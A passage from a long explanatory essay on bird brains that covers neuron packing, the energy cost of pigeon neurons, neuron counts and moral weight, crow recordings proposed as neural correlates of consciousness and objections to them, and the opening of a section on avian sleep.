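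Kverková and colleagues also compared brains of equal weight. Reptile brains have the fewest neurons. Most birds and most mammals share a middle level, so a duck's brain has about as many neurons as an ordinary mammal's brain of the same weight. The core land birds share the highest level with monkeys and apes, which does not quite match the 2016 finding that parrots and songbirds have twice as many neurons as primates. The results probably differ partly because the newer sample includes hawks and owls, and partly because the statistical method allows for how closely species are related.

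The results suggest that flight alone does not explain the dense packing, because pigeons and ducks are strong fliers but did not reach the highest density. Flight is a popular explanation, however. The University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* credits the packing to flight "selecting for light weight", and *Bird brains* offers a similar account. Flight might still have contributed in lineages that had some other use for more neurons. A parrot that benefits from a large pallium, for example, has more reason than a monkey to keep it light, because the parrot flies.

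### Small cells and short connections

In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do. A neuron in a bigger brain may have to send its fibre further, and longer fibres and more widely spread dendrites take up room. The pallium therefore gains weight faster than it gains neurons. If its weight grew in proportion to the number of neurons to the power 1.5, for example, doubling the neurons would make it 2.8 times as heavy. In songbirds and parrots the exponent is close to 1, so doubling the neurons only about doubles its weight. Primates share this unusual pattern, which is one reason they too can have so many neurons.

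According to Vanderbilt University, Herculano-Houzel's explanation is that birds keep most neurons small and connected to near neighbours. Only a small proportion grow large enough to make long connections, so the average size stays low. In the table above, a carrion crow's neurons are only slightly more crowded than a chicken's, but its pallium is about five times as heavy. The crow stands out because its neurons stayed small while its brain grew.

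Close packing also shortens the distances signals travel. Doubling the number of neurons per gram brings neighbouring neurons about 20 per cent closer together, because spacing varies inversely with the cube root of density. *Bird brains* suggests that this may let birds process information faster. Speed would also depend on the fibres, since thin ones carry signals more slowly than thick ones.

It is not known how birds came to have small neurons. They might be an adaptation to flight. Herculano-Houzel points out that adding small neurons might instead be the ancestral way to enlarge a brain, and that mammals might have departed from it. Biologists have also proposed that small neurons are a by-product of small genomes. Birds have less DNA in each cell than mammals do, and cells with less DNA tend to be smaller. Small cells exchange oxygen quickly for their volume, so the heavy demands of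 flight could have favoured small genomes.

However, the cavities that bone cells left in dinosaur fossils suggest that some dinosaurs already had small cells and small genomes before their descendants flew. If so, flight might have kept genomes small without causing them to shrink in the first place. A small genome also would not explain why a crow has so many more neurons than a pigeon of the same weight.

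Compactness may have had a drawback, because a brain made mostly of small, locally connected cells has to rely on relatively few neurons to link distant regions. Those neurons matter most to global workspace theory, but the cell counts can't show how many of them a crow has.

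## What a bird's brain costs to run, and whether size matters for consciousness

Neurons add to the weight a bird must carry, and they also use a lot of energy because they signal electrically. Whenever a neuron fires or receives a signal, charged atoms cross its membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* cites theoretical estimates that neurons use nearly half their energy recovering from firing and about a third recovering from incoming signals, though newer measurements suggest that firing takes less energy than this. A person's brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy.

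### Why so many neurons looked unaffordable

Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only about 40 per cent across mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans, although the human brain weighs about 3,600 times as much as the mouse's. Researchers had previously assumed that large neurons need more energy than small ones. She multiplied published figures for glucose use per gram by the weight of each brain, then divided by its number of neurons. The average neuron used 5.79 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles of glucose a minute, or about 3.5 billion molecules, and use per neuron did not depend on how densely the neurons were packed.

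If every neuron uses about the same amount of energy, a mammal's brain needs about 6 kilocalories a day for each billion neurons, whatever the brain weighs. By that rule, a bird's small neurons would save weight but no energy. A raven, with 2.17 billion neurons in its whole brain, would need about 13 kilocalories a day for them. Herculano-Houzel's estimate for a marmoset, a small monkey with 636 million neurons, is 3.8 kilocalories a day.

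### What the pigeon scans showed

In 2022 Kaya von Eugen and colleagues published the first estimate for a bird. According to Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals*, they injected ten pigeons with a radioactive substance similar to glucose and tracked it through the brain using positron emission tomography (PET). They combined the scans with blood samples to calculate how much glucose each gram of tissue used. To get a figure per neuron, they divided this by the number of neurons per gram from the 2016 study of 28 bird species.

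Von Eugen's team scanned pigeons both awake and under anaesthesia. Neuroscience News' *Bird Neurons Use Three Times Less Glucose Than Mammalian Neurons* gives the awake birds' glucose use as 27.29 micromoles per 100 grams of brain a minute, or 1.86 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles per neuron. The per-neuron figure is a little under a third of the mammalian average. The table compares the pigeon with four of Herculano-Houzel's species. Its figure for pigeon neurons per gram is von Eugen's glucose use per gram divided by glucose use per neuron.

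| Animal | Brain weight | Glucose per gram per minute | Neurons per gram | Glucose per neuron per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 0.89 µmol | 170 million | 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ µmol |
| Rat | 1.8 g | 0.68 µmol | 111 million | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ µmol |
| Macaque | 87 g | 0.36 µmol | 73 million | 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ µmol |
| Human | 1,509 g | 0.31 µmol | 57 million | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ µmol |
| Pigeon | about 2 g | 0.27 µmol | 147 million | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ µmol |

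The figure per gram is the more reliable of the two because it doesn't depend on neuron counts from other pigeons. A pigeon's brain weighs about as much as a rat's and has more neurons per gram, yet each gram uses less than half as much glucose as a gram of rat brain.

A 2-gram pigeon brain uses about 0.55 micromoles of glucose a minute, or 0.14 grams a day, which supplies a little under 0.6 kilocalories. If its roughly 290 million neurons each used as much energy as a typical mammalian neuron, the brain would need about 1.8 kilocalories a day.

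Von Eugen's team measured only pigeons, so any figure for a crow is an extrapolation. If a raven's neurons use as much energy as a pigeon's, its brain needs about 4.2 kilocalories a day instead of 13. A marmoset's brain needs close to the same amount but has less than a third as many neurons.

The true figure for a raven could well be higher. In mammals, a neuron in the cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, so the average per neuron depends on how an animal's neurons are spread across its brain. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024) report in *Why birds are smart* that the raven has 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, more than half its total, whereas the pigeon has only about a quarter of its neurons there. If pallial neurons also use more glucose than others in birds, a raven's average neuron uses more than a pigeon's.

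### Why the neurons might be cheap

The obvious explanation for pigeon neurons' low glucose use is that they are small, so they have less membrane to maintain. Herculano-Houzel, who did not take part in the pigeon study, told Scientific American that the energy saving is "exactly the math you'd expect" given how densely birds' neurons are packed. Von Eugen thinks the saving is too large for cell size to be the only cause. Herculano-Houzel's own data support von Eugen's view. Mouse neurons are packed slightly more densely than pigeon neurons, but each uses nearly three times as much glucose. Density is only a rough guide to neuron size, though, because other cells take up space too.

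Birds' warmth may also reduce the energy their brains use. Their body temperature is about 41 °C, a few degrees higher than that of most mammals, and *A short natural history of mental time travels* notes that each electrical pulse uses less energy at higher temperatures. But any further saving may be small. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, the sodium that enters a neuron during a pulse is only 25 per cent above the theoretical minimum, so a perfectly efficient pulse would let in only a fifth less.

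Von Eugen also suggests that the layout of a bird's brain makes it easier for neurons to exchange signals. Short fibres have less membrane than long ones, so sending signals along them should take less energy. How much energy this saves is unknown. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022), Onur Güntürkün, who worked on the study, says that other factors, "currently completely unknown", probably contribute.

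Bird neurons might also signal less. In the mammalian cortex, signalling between neurons accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of glucose use, and a scan of glucose use can't distinguish an efficient neuron from one that signals less. Von Eugen and colleagues write that pigeons can support their many neurons without "compromising neuronal signaling", but establishing that would require recording the neurons' activity as well as their glucose use.

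Von Eugen would like to study chickens, crows, parrots and crocodiles next. Crocodiles are birds' closest living relatives but are cold-blooded, so if their neurons also use little energy, warmth is less likely to be the main reason that birds' neurons do.

### The cost of growing a brain

An animal's brain also needs energy while it is growing. In *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) apply the expensive brain hypothesis to young animals. According to this hypothesis, brain size is limited by how reliably an animal can supply its brain with energy. The brain can't reduce its energy use much when food runs short, and an interruption in supply can do lasting harm. A larger brain can therefore evolve only if a species gets more food or uses less energy for something else, such as digestion or reproduction.

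Young animals have the most trouble meeting their brains' energy needs. A developing brain uses more energy per gram than a mature one because it is forming and removing connections, and young animals aren't yet good at finding food. Chicks of some species, such as chickens, leave the nest and feed themselves soon after hatching, and their brains grow relatively slowly. Crows and parrots hatch helpless, and their parents feed them until they can fly. Their brains have finished growing by then, so the parents have provided the energy for all of that growth.

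Michael Griesser, Carel van Schaik and their colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,176 bird species (summarised in the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Clever birds need caring parents*, 2023). Species that laid larger eggs or fed their young for longer tended to have larger brains for their body size. Parental investment explained about half of the variation in relative brain size, more than ecology and social life did. Migratory species had smaller brains than sedentary ones, perhaps because long flights use energy that a larger brain would need. These are correlations, and the influence probably runs both ways, since larger-brained parents may be better at finding food for their young.

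In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) extended the comparison to fishes, amphibians, reptiles and mammals. Across vertebrates, species with larger newborns and warmer bodies had larger brains, and the two effects strengthened each other. They suggest that warmth matters because the brain's energy use falls less than the rest of the body's as an animal cools, so the brain uses a larger share of a cold animal's energy. This would explain why large brains and warm blood go together without relying on Humphrey's claim that feeling depends on warmth.

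### What the theories imply about size

A pigeon can evidently get enough energy to run its neurons, and a crow probably can too. The argument from flight then depends on whether having fewer neurons than a monkey, or using less energy, makes an animal less conscious. Adam Shriver observes in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight* that most leading theories of consciousness contain no claim about neuron number.

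Global workspace theory implies a minimum number of neurons, because a brain needs enough of them to form specialised processors and hubs and to produce a self-sustaining burst of activity. A smaller workspace might broadcast less detailed information, but a percept that triggered this burst would still be conscious. Recurrent processing theory requires even fewer neurons, since a small sensory pathway can contain feedback loops.

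Size could matter more in integrated information theory, because adding units to a suitably arranged system can raise Φ. But how the units are arranged can matter far more than how many there are, as it did in the theorists' six-unit model networks.

Energy use is not a requirement for consciousness in any of the three theories. If a bird's neuron has the same effects on other neurons as a mammal's but uses a third of the energy, it should contribute just as much to experience. Integrated information theorists even think a silent neuron can contribute, as long as it could fire.

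*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists suitable organisation and sufficient brain volume among the conditions for consciousness, where "sufficient" means enough to support working memory and long-term memory. Researchers can test for these abilities directly, and crows have both. Volume would be a poor substitute for such tests, because a pallium can be large but sparsely packed with neurons, as the ostrich's is.

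A sceptic could still propose a minimum number of pallial neurons for consciousness, but it would be hard to find one that excludes birds and not mammals. Herculano-Houzel gives 31 million neurons for a rat's cortex, 13 million for a mouse's and 10 million for a smoky shrew's. A pigeon has about 80 million in its pallium and a carrion crow about 670 million. The bird figures cover a slightly wider set of structures, but this is unlikely to account for such a large gap. A minimum above the pigeon's count would also exclude rats, so the argument would no longer be about flight.

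### Most human neurons are in the cerebellum

People who lose nearly all of their cerebellum, and with it about four-fifths of their neurons, report no loss of experience. This is the best evidence that experience doesn't depend on the total number of neurons, though the number in the cortex might still matter. Energy use is another possible measure, and it matches what people lose after brain damage better than the number of neurons does. *From fossils to mind* reports that the cerebellum uses only about 10 per cent of the human brain's energy, whereas the cortex, with about a fifth of the neurons, uses nearly 60 per cent.

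But energy use is not a good measure of experience either. A gram of mouse brain uses nearly three times as much glucose as a gram of human brain, yet few people would conclude that mice have richer experience. Young brains also use some of their energy to build connections. Cortical neurons may use so much energy because they exchange so many signals. If so, the signals could matter to experience, and the energy would matter only because it powers them.

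### Neuron counts and moral weight

Some writers instead use neuron counts to estimate an animal's moral weight, which is how much its welfare should count in moral decisions. Shriver quotes a draft of *What We Owe the Future* in which William MacAskill suggests weighting animals' interests by their number of neurons as "a very rough heuristic". A person has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so on this approach a given improvement in one person's welfare would count as much as the same improvement for 390 chickens.

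The result depends heavily on which neurons we count. If we leave out the cerebellum and compare the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex with the 124 million in a chicken's pallium, the ratio falls from 390 to about 130.

In his 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals, Shriver rejects neuron counts as the only measure of moral weight. One argument for using them is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and intelligence increases moral weight. Shriver replies that we don't discount a child's pain just because the child would do worse on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since a person in pain can think about how soon it will end.

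Another argument is that more neurons produce more intense pleasure and pain. Shriver finds little evidence for this in people. Some studies link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker area of cortex, while others link more pain with less brain volume. Brain imaging has not produced a reliable measure of pain either, and the pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons. However, these studies only compare people, and Shriver acknowledges that neuron numbers differ much more between species.

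Neuron counts might still indicate which mental abilities an animal is likely to have. Shriver accepts that every ability needs some minimum number of neurons, but he thinks it is better to test for the ability itself. Bees have tiny brains but can recognise with one sense objects they learned through another, and they appear to play. Neuron counts also leave out how quickly neurons exchange signals.

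The best case that neuron counts matter begins with the view that consciousness is identical to some physical property of neural tissue. If so, a brain with more of the right tissue may have more consciousness. Someone who instead defines mental states by what they do can argue that extra neurons let an animal represent more, and so suffer and enjoy in more ways. A thought experiment also supports the case. Suppose a thousand small brains, each able to suffer, gradually joined to form one large brain. It would be odd if the large brain's suffering mattered no more than that of one of the small brains.

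These arguments give some reason to think that neurons matter, but not that moral weight rises in proportion to their number. The combined mind might use its extra neurons to see more detail or plan further ahead without feeling more pain. Another proposal is that large brains contain many smaller conscious systems, each with its own welfare. Rethink Priorities advises against acting on this idea, partly because a group of neurons inside a brain is unlikely to have the right relationships to the senses, behaviour and other mental states.

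Shriver would include neuron counts as one part of a combined score, and thinks using them would be better than ignoring animals altogether. Even a measure based only on neurons gives crows a fairly high score, as long as it leaves out the cerebellum. A raven's pallium has about a thirteenth as many neurons as the human cortex, and a macaque's cortex has about a ninth.

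## What neurons in crows' brains show about conscious perception

A crow's brain may have enough neurons and suitable wiring for conscious perception, but researchers have to record from it to learn what it does when the bird sees something. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020) recorded from two carrion crows and found neurons in the NCL whose activity matched what a crow reported seeing, even when the picture on the screen stayed the same. They argue that this is "an empirical marker of avian consciousness".

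### A faint square and a coloured cue

*Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons* (Wagener and Nieder, 2024) describes the method in detail and reanalyses the same recordings. The two crows, hand-raised one-year-old males, sat in a dark box facing a screen. A crow began each trial by turning its head towards the screen and then had to keep still.

In half the trials, a grey square appeared for 0.3 seconds after 0.6 seconds of darkness, and in the other half the screen stayed black. The researchers used five levels of brightness for the square, adjusted for each bird. The crows detected the two brightest squares almost every time and the two faintest about half the time.

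The screen then stayed black for 2.5 seconds before a coloured cue appeared. If the cue was red, a crow that had seen the square had to nod, and a crow that had seen nothing had to keep still. A blue cue reversed the rule. Correct answers earned a food pellet or a mealworm.

The cue separates what the crow perceived from how it was going to move. Red and blue were equally likely, so a crow that had seen the square couldn't know during the delay whether it would have to nod. If a neuron fires during the delay whenever the crow later reports a square, its activity can't be preparation for the nod, because half of those reports require the bird to stay still. The crow could still prepare a conditional plan, such as "nod if the cue is red", so the activity might reflect getting ready to use a decision.

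### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each trial has four possible outcomes. The crow can report a square that was there (a hit) or fail to report it (a miss). When there was no square, it can correctly report nothing (a correct rejection) or report a square anyway (a false alarm). Wagener and Nieder call a neuron a "yes" neuron if it fires more when the crow reports a square and a "no" neuron if it fires more when the crow reports nothing. The table shows how each type should fire if its activity follows the crow's percept.

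| Trial | On the screen | Crow's answer | "Yes" neuron | "No" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, clear square | Bright square | Seen | Fires more | Fires less |
| Hit, faint square | Faint square | Seen | Fires more | Fires less |
| Miss | Faint square | Not seen | Fires less | Fires more |
| Correct rejection | Nothing | Not seen | Fires less | Fires more |
| False alarm | Nothing | Seen | Fires more | Fires less |

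A neuron that responded only to brightness would fire equally whether the crow reported a faint square or missed it, whereas one that tracked what the crow perceived would respond to a missed square as it would to a blank screen.

False alarms are a further test. If a crow knew it had seen nothing but nodded at the wrong time because it mixed up the colour rule, a "yes" neuron should not respond. If the neuron fires as it does on a hit, the mistake probably arose earlier, when the crow judged whether a square was there.

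### How many neurons followed the report

The researchers recorded 480 NCL neurons over nearly 41,000 trials. Of these, 262 fired differently on hits with clear squares than on correct rejections, 155 of them while the square was on the screen and 165 during the delay (some did both). When the square was faint, 21 of the 155 (14 per cent) also fired differently on hits than on misses while it was on the screen, and 47 of the 165 (28 per cent) did so during the delay.

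At the study's statistical threshold, about 8 neurons in each group would pass by chance. The result for the delay is therefore solid, while many of the 21 neurons from the stimulus period may be false positives.

Individual neurons distinguished hits from misses only weakly. If we picked one hit and one miss at random, both with faint squares, and guessed that the hit was the trial in which a "yes" neuron fired more during the delay, we would be right about 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. "No" neurons, which fired more on misses, were about as accurate. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected the neurons for telling hits from misses.

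They did not use false alarms to select neurons, so false alarms give a fairer test. For these trials, the figures for the delay were 54 per cent for "yes" neurons and 56 per cent for "no" neurons, both significantly but only slightly above chance. False alarms were rare, which makes the estimates noisy, and some may have been slips with the colour rule, which would make any real effect look smaller. Still, Nieder's claim that these responses "reliably predicted" the crows' conscious percept is too strong for single neurons.

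Groups of neurons were more informative than single neurons. Wagener and Nieder trained a computer program to use the activity of many neurons at once to distinguish trials in which a crow reported a faint square from trials in which it missed one. They then tested the program on trials with a clear square or no square. It could often tell these apart, especially just after the square appeared and again near the end of the delay, so the pattern of activity when a crow reported a faint square resembled the pattern for a clear one.

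### Two stages, and two readings of them

Activity in the NCL mostly reflected the brightness of the square early in the trial and the crow's report later. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* (Ehret and Romand, 2022) puts the early response at about 225 milliseconds after the square appeared and the activity that went with the crow's answer at roughly 380 to 1,000 milliseconds. The paper illustrates these times with single example neurons, so they are approximate.

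Nieder compares this sequence with the primate cortex, where early activity mainly reflects unconscious vision and activity that correlates with experience comes later. The sequence also fits global workspace theory, since ignition would keep the activity going after the square had disappeared. The NCL would be a natural place for ignition because it is a hub.

Ehret and Romand interpret the same recordings differently. They take the early peak, which varied with the square's brightness, as the sign that the crow was aware of the square, and the later activity as preparation for a response. If they mean a particular movement, that is hard to accept, because the crow could not know which response to make until it saw the coloured cue. Still, the timing of the activity establishes little by itself, because nobody has an independent way to tell which stage, if either, goes with experience in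 a crow.

The signal in the later stage also varied over time. In the "no" neurons, information about the report rose soon after the square appeared, faded during the first half of the delay and rose again towards the end. In the "yes" neurons, it fluctuated, then increased shortly before the cue. A supporter of the workspace reading can say that different neurons take turns keeping a percept active. But we would also expect an increase just before the cue if the crow was getting ready to apply its decision.

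### Neurons that signal nothing

Wagener and Nieder reanalysed the recordings to test whether, as researchers usually assume, the brain represents a seen stimulus by firing and an unseen one by doing nothing in particular. During the delay, 47 neurons followed the report, of which 19 were "yes" neurons and 28 were "no" neurons. While the square was on the screen, 3 were "yes" neurons, 17 were "no" neurons and one was neither.

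"No" neurons fired about 5.6 pulses a second before a trial began and were still firing at that rate just before the square was due. When the crow saw a square, their firing fell below this resting rate. On blank trials, it rose above the resting rate after an average of 408 milliseconds, whereas "yes" neurons responded to a clear square after 179 milliseconds. So the early "no" signal consists largely of neurons firing less when the crow sees something, and active signalling of absence comes only after the square would have disappeared.

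Primates have similar neurons. In a study of macaques cited by Wagener and Nieder, prefrontal neurons fired when the animal reported that nothing was there, mostly during the delay. In another, of people with epilepsy, some neurons in the parietal cortex fired more for faint vibrations that the person missed. Wagener and Nieder suggest that the absence of a stimulus can ignite the workspace, as a stimulus can, if that absence matters to the animal. No light from the screen could excite the "no" neurons on a blank trial, so some process inside the brain must excite them, but Wagener and Nieder leave open what that process is.

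Training might produce "no" neurons even if the crow doesn't experience absence the way a person does when they notice that the biscuits have gone. The crow earned food as often for reporting that nothing was there as for reporting a square, and Wagener and Nieder describe a model in which rewards gradually turn unselective neurons into specialists for one category. They also mention that artificial networks built to recognise objects develop units tuned to the number zero, which few people would take as a sign that the networks experience emptiness.

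One would also expect two matched groups of neurons, one for each answer, if the NCL were choosing between two options. Some models of awareness predict the same balance, so the finding is consistent with both accounts. But it makes it harder to describe the "yes" neurons simply as the ones that switch on with experience.

### Attention in the same region

A crow is more likely to notice a faint square when it is paying more attention. Neurons whose activity seems to track the percept might therefore be tracking attention, which varies from trial to trial. Hahn, Fongaro and Rose (2025) show in *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows* that attention has a large effect on the NCL.

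In one experiment, two carrion crows saw three coloured squares, one above another. After a delay the squares reappeared, and in half the trials one had changed colour. The crow had to peck the square that had changed, or the centre of the screen if none had. In some trials, a cue at the start marked the only place where a change could occur. With the cue, median hit rates ranged from 89 to 100 per cent, depending on the bird and the place.

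Of 356 NCL neurons, 29 per cent had responses that depended only on which place the cue had marked, 4 per cent only on colour and 23 per cent on both. The neurons carried information about a square's colour when the cue had marked that square's place, but almost none when the cue had marked another place, although all three squares were visible.

In trials without a cue, the crows chose for themselves where to attend, although Hahn and colleagues had expected them to spread their attention over all three squares. The neurons then behaved much as they did after a cue. The selection therefore came from the crow's own strategy and did not depend on a mark on the screen. Psychologists call this endogenous attention.

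This makes the NCL look more like the primate prefrontal cortex, and it's the kind of selection that a global workspace would need. But it also gives sceptics another explanation of the 2020 result. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* (2025) notes that researchers can mistake attention, memory and the act of reporting for consciousness, and that people's detailed descriptions of what they saw help to rule these out. Crows can't provide such descriptions. Attention alone would not easily explain why a neuron fires on a false alarm, when there is no square to attend to, but a remembered decision would.

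### Gutfreund's objections

Gutfreund accepts the recordings and admires the use of the coloured cue, but he makes three objections to inferring consciousness from the neurons' activity.

He argues that the crows make a perceptual decision, whether to follow the rule for "square" or the rule for "no square", rather than report an experience. An animal might make such a decision without feeling anything. One reply is that a person who presses a button for "I saw it" is also only performing an action, which we call a report because we can ask the person what the button means. The crow's answer does have some features of a report: it concerns something no longer on the screen, the crow holds it for 2.5 seconds, and it isn't tied to one movement.

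The crow data are good evidence for access consciousness. Gutfreund says that Nieder and his colleagues concede it is unclear whether crows also have phenomenal consciousness. Gutfreund thinks it makes no sense to speak of access consciousness without feeling, because otherwise every animal that uses information would have it. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks experience is just the wide availability of information, but the crow data give no reason to adopt that view.

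Gutfreund also objects that any perceptual decision would produce the same pattern. When the evidence is ambiguous, an animal sometimes chooses one way and sometimes the other, and something in its brain must differ between the two cases. Finding neurons whose activity differs is therefore expected, and doesn't show that their activity reflects conscious experience.

Supporters answer that researchers treat similar results in monkeys as evidence about conscious vision. In a study Nieder describes, faint stimuli activated the visual areas V1 and V4 whether or not a monkey reported them, but only those it reported caused sudden, strong and lasting activity in the prefrontal cortex. *The conscious crow* argues that the crow results are also a marker of consciousness in birds, since the tasks and the neurons' behaviour are so alike. This demand for consistency is fair. Anyone who accepts the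 monkey evidence and rejects the crow evidence needs a reason other than the missing neocortex, because the experiment was meant to test whether its absence matters.

But consistency can also count against the crow evidence. Gutfreund cites similar signals in the superior colliculus of macaques and in the touch system of mice, which nobody claimed were correlates of consciousness. The macaque study even concerned an "abstract" decision, so separating a decision from a movement is not enough to single out the crows. Supporters have a better answer in other monkey experiments, cited by Wagener and Nieder, in which neurons followed the monkey's percept although the monkey did not have to report anything. Without a task, there is less reason to think that the neurons' activity reflects only a decision, but nobody has shown in crows that neurons follow the percept when there is no task.

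Gutfreund's remaining objection is that the criterion would count far too many animals as conscious. All animals combine noisy information from their senses with their internal state and act on the result, and their nervous systems must represent the choice somehow. The natural response is to also require the animal to hold the information over a delay and then apply an arbitrary rule to it, and he himself says that not all animals can learn such rules. But this tighter criterion relies on memory and flexible behaviour, so the neurons add little to the case for consciousness. Gutfreund also cites research on unconscious working memory in people, which suggests that holding information over a delay is not a reliable sign of experience.

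*The conscious crow* accepts the consequence more readily. It raises the possibility that consciousness in its most basic form is a "rather mundane" process that helps many animals, including invertebrates, keep track of what currently matters. On that view, it is not a problem if the criterion applies widely, but someone who already doubts that insects feel anything will conclude that the criterion is wrong.

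### Crows that judge moving dots

In October 2026 Philipp Schmidbauer and Andreas Nieder published a study in *Science* that bears directly on the second of these objections, though they make no claim in it about consciousness. They gave two male carrion crows a task that researchers have long used with monkeys and people. White dots moved on a black screen, some of them together to the left or right and the rest at random. The crow pecked a target on the left or right to show the dots' overall direction. Cockerill (2026), in *Two Crows Took a Classic Psychology Test*, reports that each bird trained for more than 100 sessions before the researchers collected data.

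The crows answered in about 235 milliseconds on average, roughly half the time that monkeys and people take. According to Live Science's *Crows may make lightning-fast decisions, sometimes twice as fast as humans*, the human figures come from earlier studies, so differences in equipment, training or response type could explain some of the gap. The crows were not just guessing, since their accuracy rose from 56–57 per cent when only 3 per cent of the dots moved together to close to 100 per cent when the direction was clear, according to Daily Baltic's *Carrion crows make decisions twice as fast as primates* (2026).

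Schmidbauer and Nieder also recorded 248 neurons in the NCL. About 70 milliseconds after the dots began to move, and about 170 milliseconds before the peck, the neurons' activity already differed with the direction of motion. The University of Tübingen press release *Krähen entscheiden doppelt so schnell wie Menschen und Affen* (idw, 2026) describes activity then building up gradually to a limit, at which the crow responded. This matches a standard model of decisions in primates, in which the brain adds up evidence for each option until one has enough. Stronger motion made the neurons' activity rise more.

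In some trials all the dots moved at random, so there was no correct answer. Schmidbauer (2026) reports in a conference abstract, *Neurons in the Crow NCL Accumulate Evidence During Rapid Decision-Making*, that the neurons' activity still predicted which side the crow would choose, as it also did when the crow made an error.

This supports Gutfreund's point about the criterion. In 2020 Nieder's group counted a difference in activity between two reports of the same stimulus as a correlate of consciousness. In 2026 they found much the same difference in the same brain region and described it as decision-making. The tasks do differ. In the 2026 task, random dots can drift slightly to one side by chance, and a crow that sees leftward motion can immediately prepare a peck to the left, so its decision and its movement are mixed. The coloured cue in the 2020 task keeps them apart. But if choice-related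 activity in the NCL can be part of a decision in one task, it can be in the other, and the 2020 experiment alone doesn't show that it isn't.

The crows judging moving dots had pecked by 235 milliseconds, well before 380 milliseconds, when report-related activity began in the faint-square task according to Ehret and Romand. This comparison is shaky because a faint square takes longer to process than bright moving dots, the crows had no reason to hurry in the faint-square task, and the two studies measured timing differently. Perhaps the NCL can make a quick decision first and form a conscious percept later. That would give Nieder two separate signals, but it would also mean that a crow can see which way something is moving, and act on it accurately, before it experiences anything.

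Calling the activity a decision does not show that it is unconscious, either. *Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring* (Pereira et al., 2021) links the gradual build-up of evidence to conscious perception in people. If the link is real, signals of this sort may be part of how a percept becomes conscious, and the dot experiment would be relevant to consciousness. Researchers would still need to show that the link holds in crows.

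### Experiments still to do

Each of the three sets of recordings comes from only two crows. Repeating the faint-square task in another laboratory, ideally with parrots or pigeons as well as crows, would show how far the findings apply beyond a pair of highly trained birds.

Binocular rivalry, which involves showing each eye a different picture, would improve on the faint square. Because the eye and early visual system are noisy, the same faint square can send a slightly stronger signal to the brain on one trial than on the next, so hits and misses may differ from the start. In rivalry both pictures are clear, and researchers compare two things the animal sees rather than comparing seeing with not seeing. Much of the evidence from monkeys comes from this method. With a crow, researchers would first have to establish that its percept alternates at all, and they would have to place the pictures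 in the narrower part of the visual field that both eyes cover.

Researchers could combine rivalry with a task that requires no report. For example, they could show stripes drifting left to one eye and right to the other, and infer from the bird's reflex movements which set it currently sees. If neurons in the NCL switched along with those movements in an untrained crow, Gutfreund's learned-decision explanation would look much weaker. If they stopped following the percept, the NCL would seem to be involved in reporting, and supporters would have to look for a crow's visual experience elsewhere, perhaps in the sensory areas. The result is hard to predict even from human data. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026), a review of recordings from inside the human brain, finds signals related to conscious vision in both visual and prefrontal areas from about 250 milliseconds.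 It says researchers still don't know how far the early prefrontal signals reflect preparation for a report.

Nieder calls for recordings from several regions at once, which a test for ignition needs. Global workspace theory predicts that when a crow looks at faint squares, the entopallium will respond on both hits and misses, while the NCL and other hubs will surge together only on hits. Activity on individual trials should also be either strong or weak, with little in between. An average over many trials can't show this, because a mix of strong and weak responses can have the same average as consistently moderate ones.

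None of the crow studies changed the neurons' activity, so they can't show that it matters to perception. Researchers could test recurrent processing theory by silencing the feedback to the entopallium during the faint-square task. If the theory is right, the crow should report fewer squares. They could also stimulate "yes" neurons on blank trials and see whether the crow has more false alarms. Gutfreund could still describe either result as a change in the crow's decisions. That explanation would be harder to defend if, with the feedback silenced, the crow still pecked accurately at squares it then reported not seeing, a pattern similar to blindsight in people.

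## Sleep, anaesthesia and whether a bird has one stream of experience

The crow recordings concern what an alert bird perceives, whereas sleep and anaesthesia provide evidence about the level of consciousness. Pennartz and colleagues contrast states in which people have experiences (perception, imagery and dreaming) with states in which they don't (dreamless sleep, anaesthesia and coma). If a bird's brain changes between these states as a human brain does, that is evidence that experience comes and goes in the bird too, though it can only be indirect because a bird can't report whether it was dreaming.

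### Slow waves and REM sleep

Birds and mammals have two main kinds of sleep. In slow-wave sleep, also called non-REM sleep, many neurons fall silent together and then fire together, which electrodes record as large waves, fewer than five a second. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, forebrain activity looks much as it does during waking, although the eyes are closed and the muscles go slack. People have their most vivid dreams in REM sleep. Tisdale, Tieri and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Properties of Brain Activity Under Two Anesthetics*, saw no unequivocal evidence of similar sleep states in any other group of animals.

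In *Wide-spread brain activation and reduced CSF flow during avian REM sleep* (2023), Ungurean, Behroozi and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 sleeping pigeons. After spending 18 days getting used to having their heads held still and hearing recordings of the scanner, the birds fell asleep within minutes. The researchers chose a breed with transparent eyelids so a camera could follow the eyes and pupils during sleep. Pigeons have hundreds of REM episodes a night, most shorter than 10 seconds.

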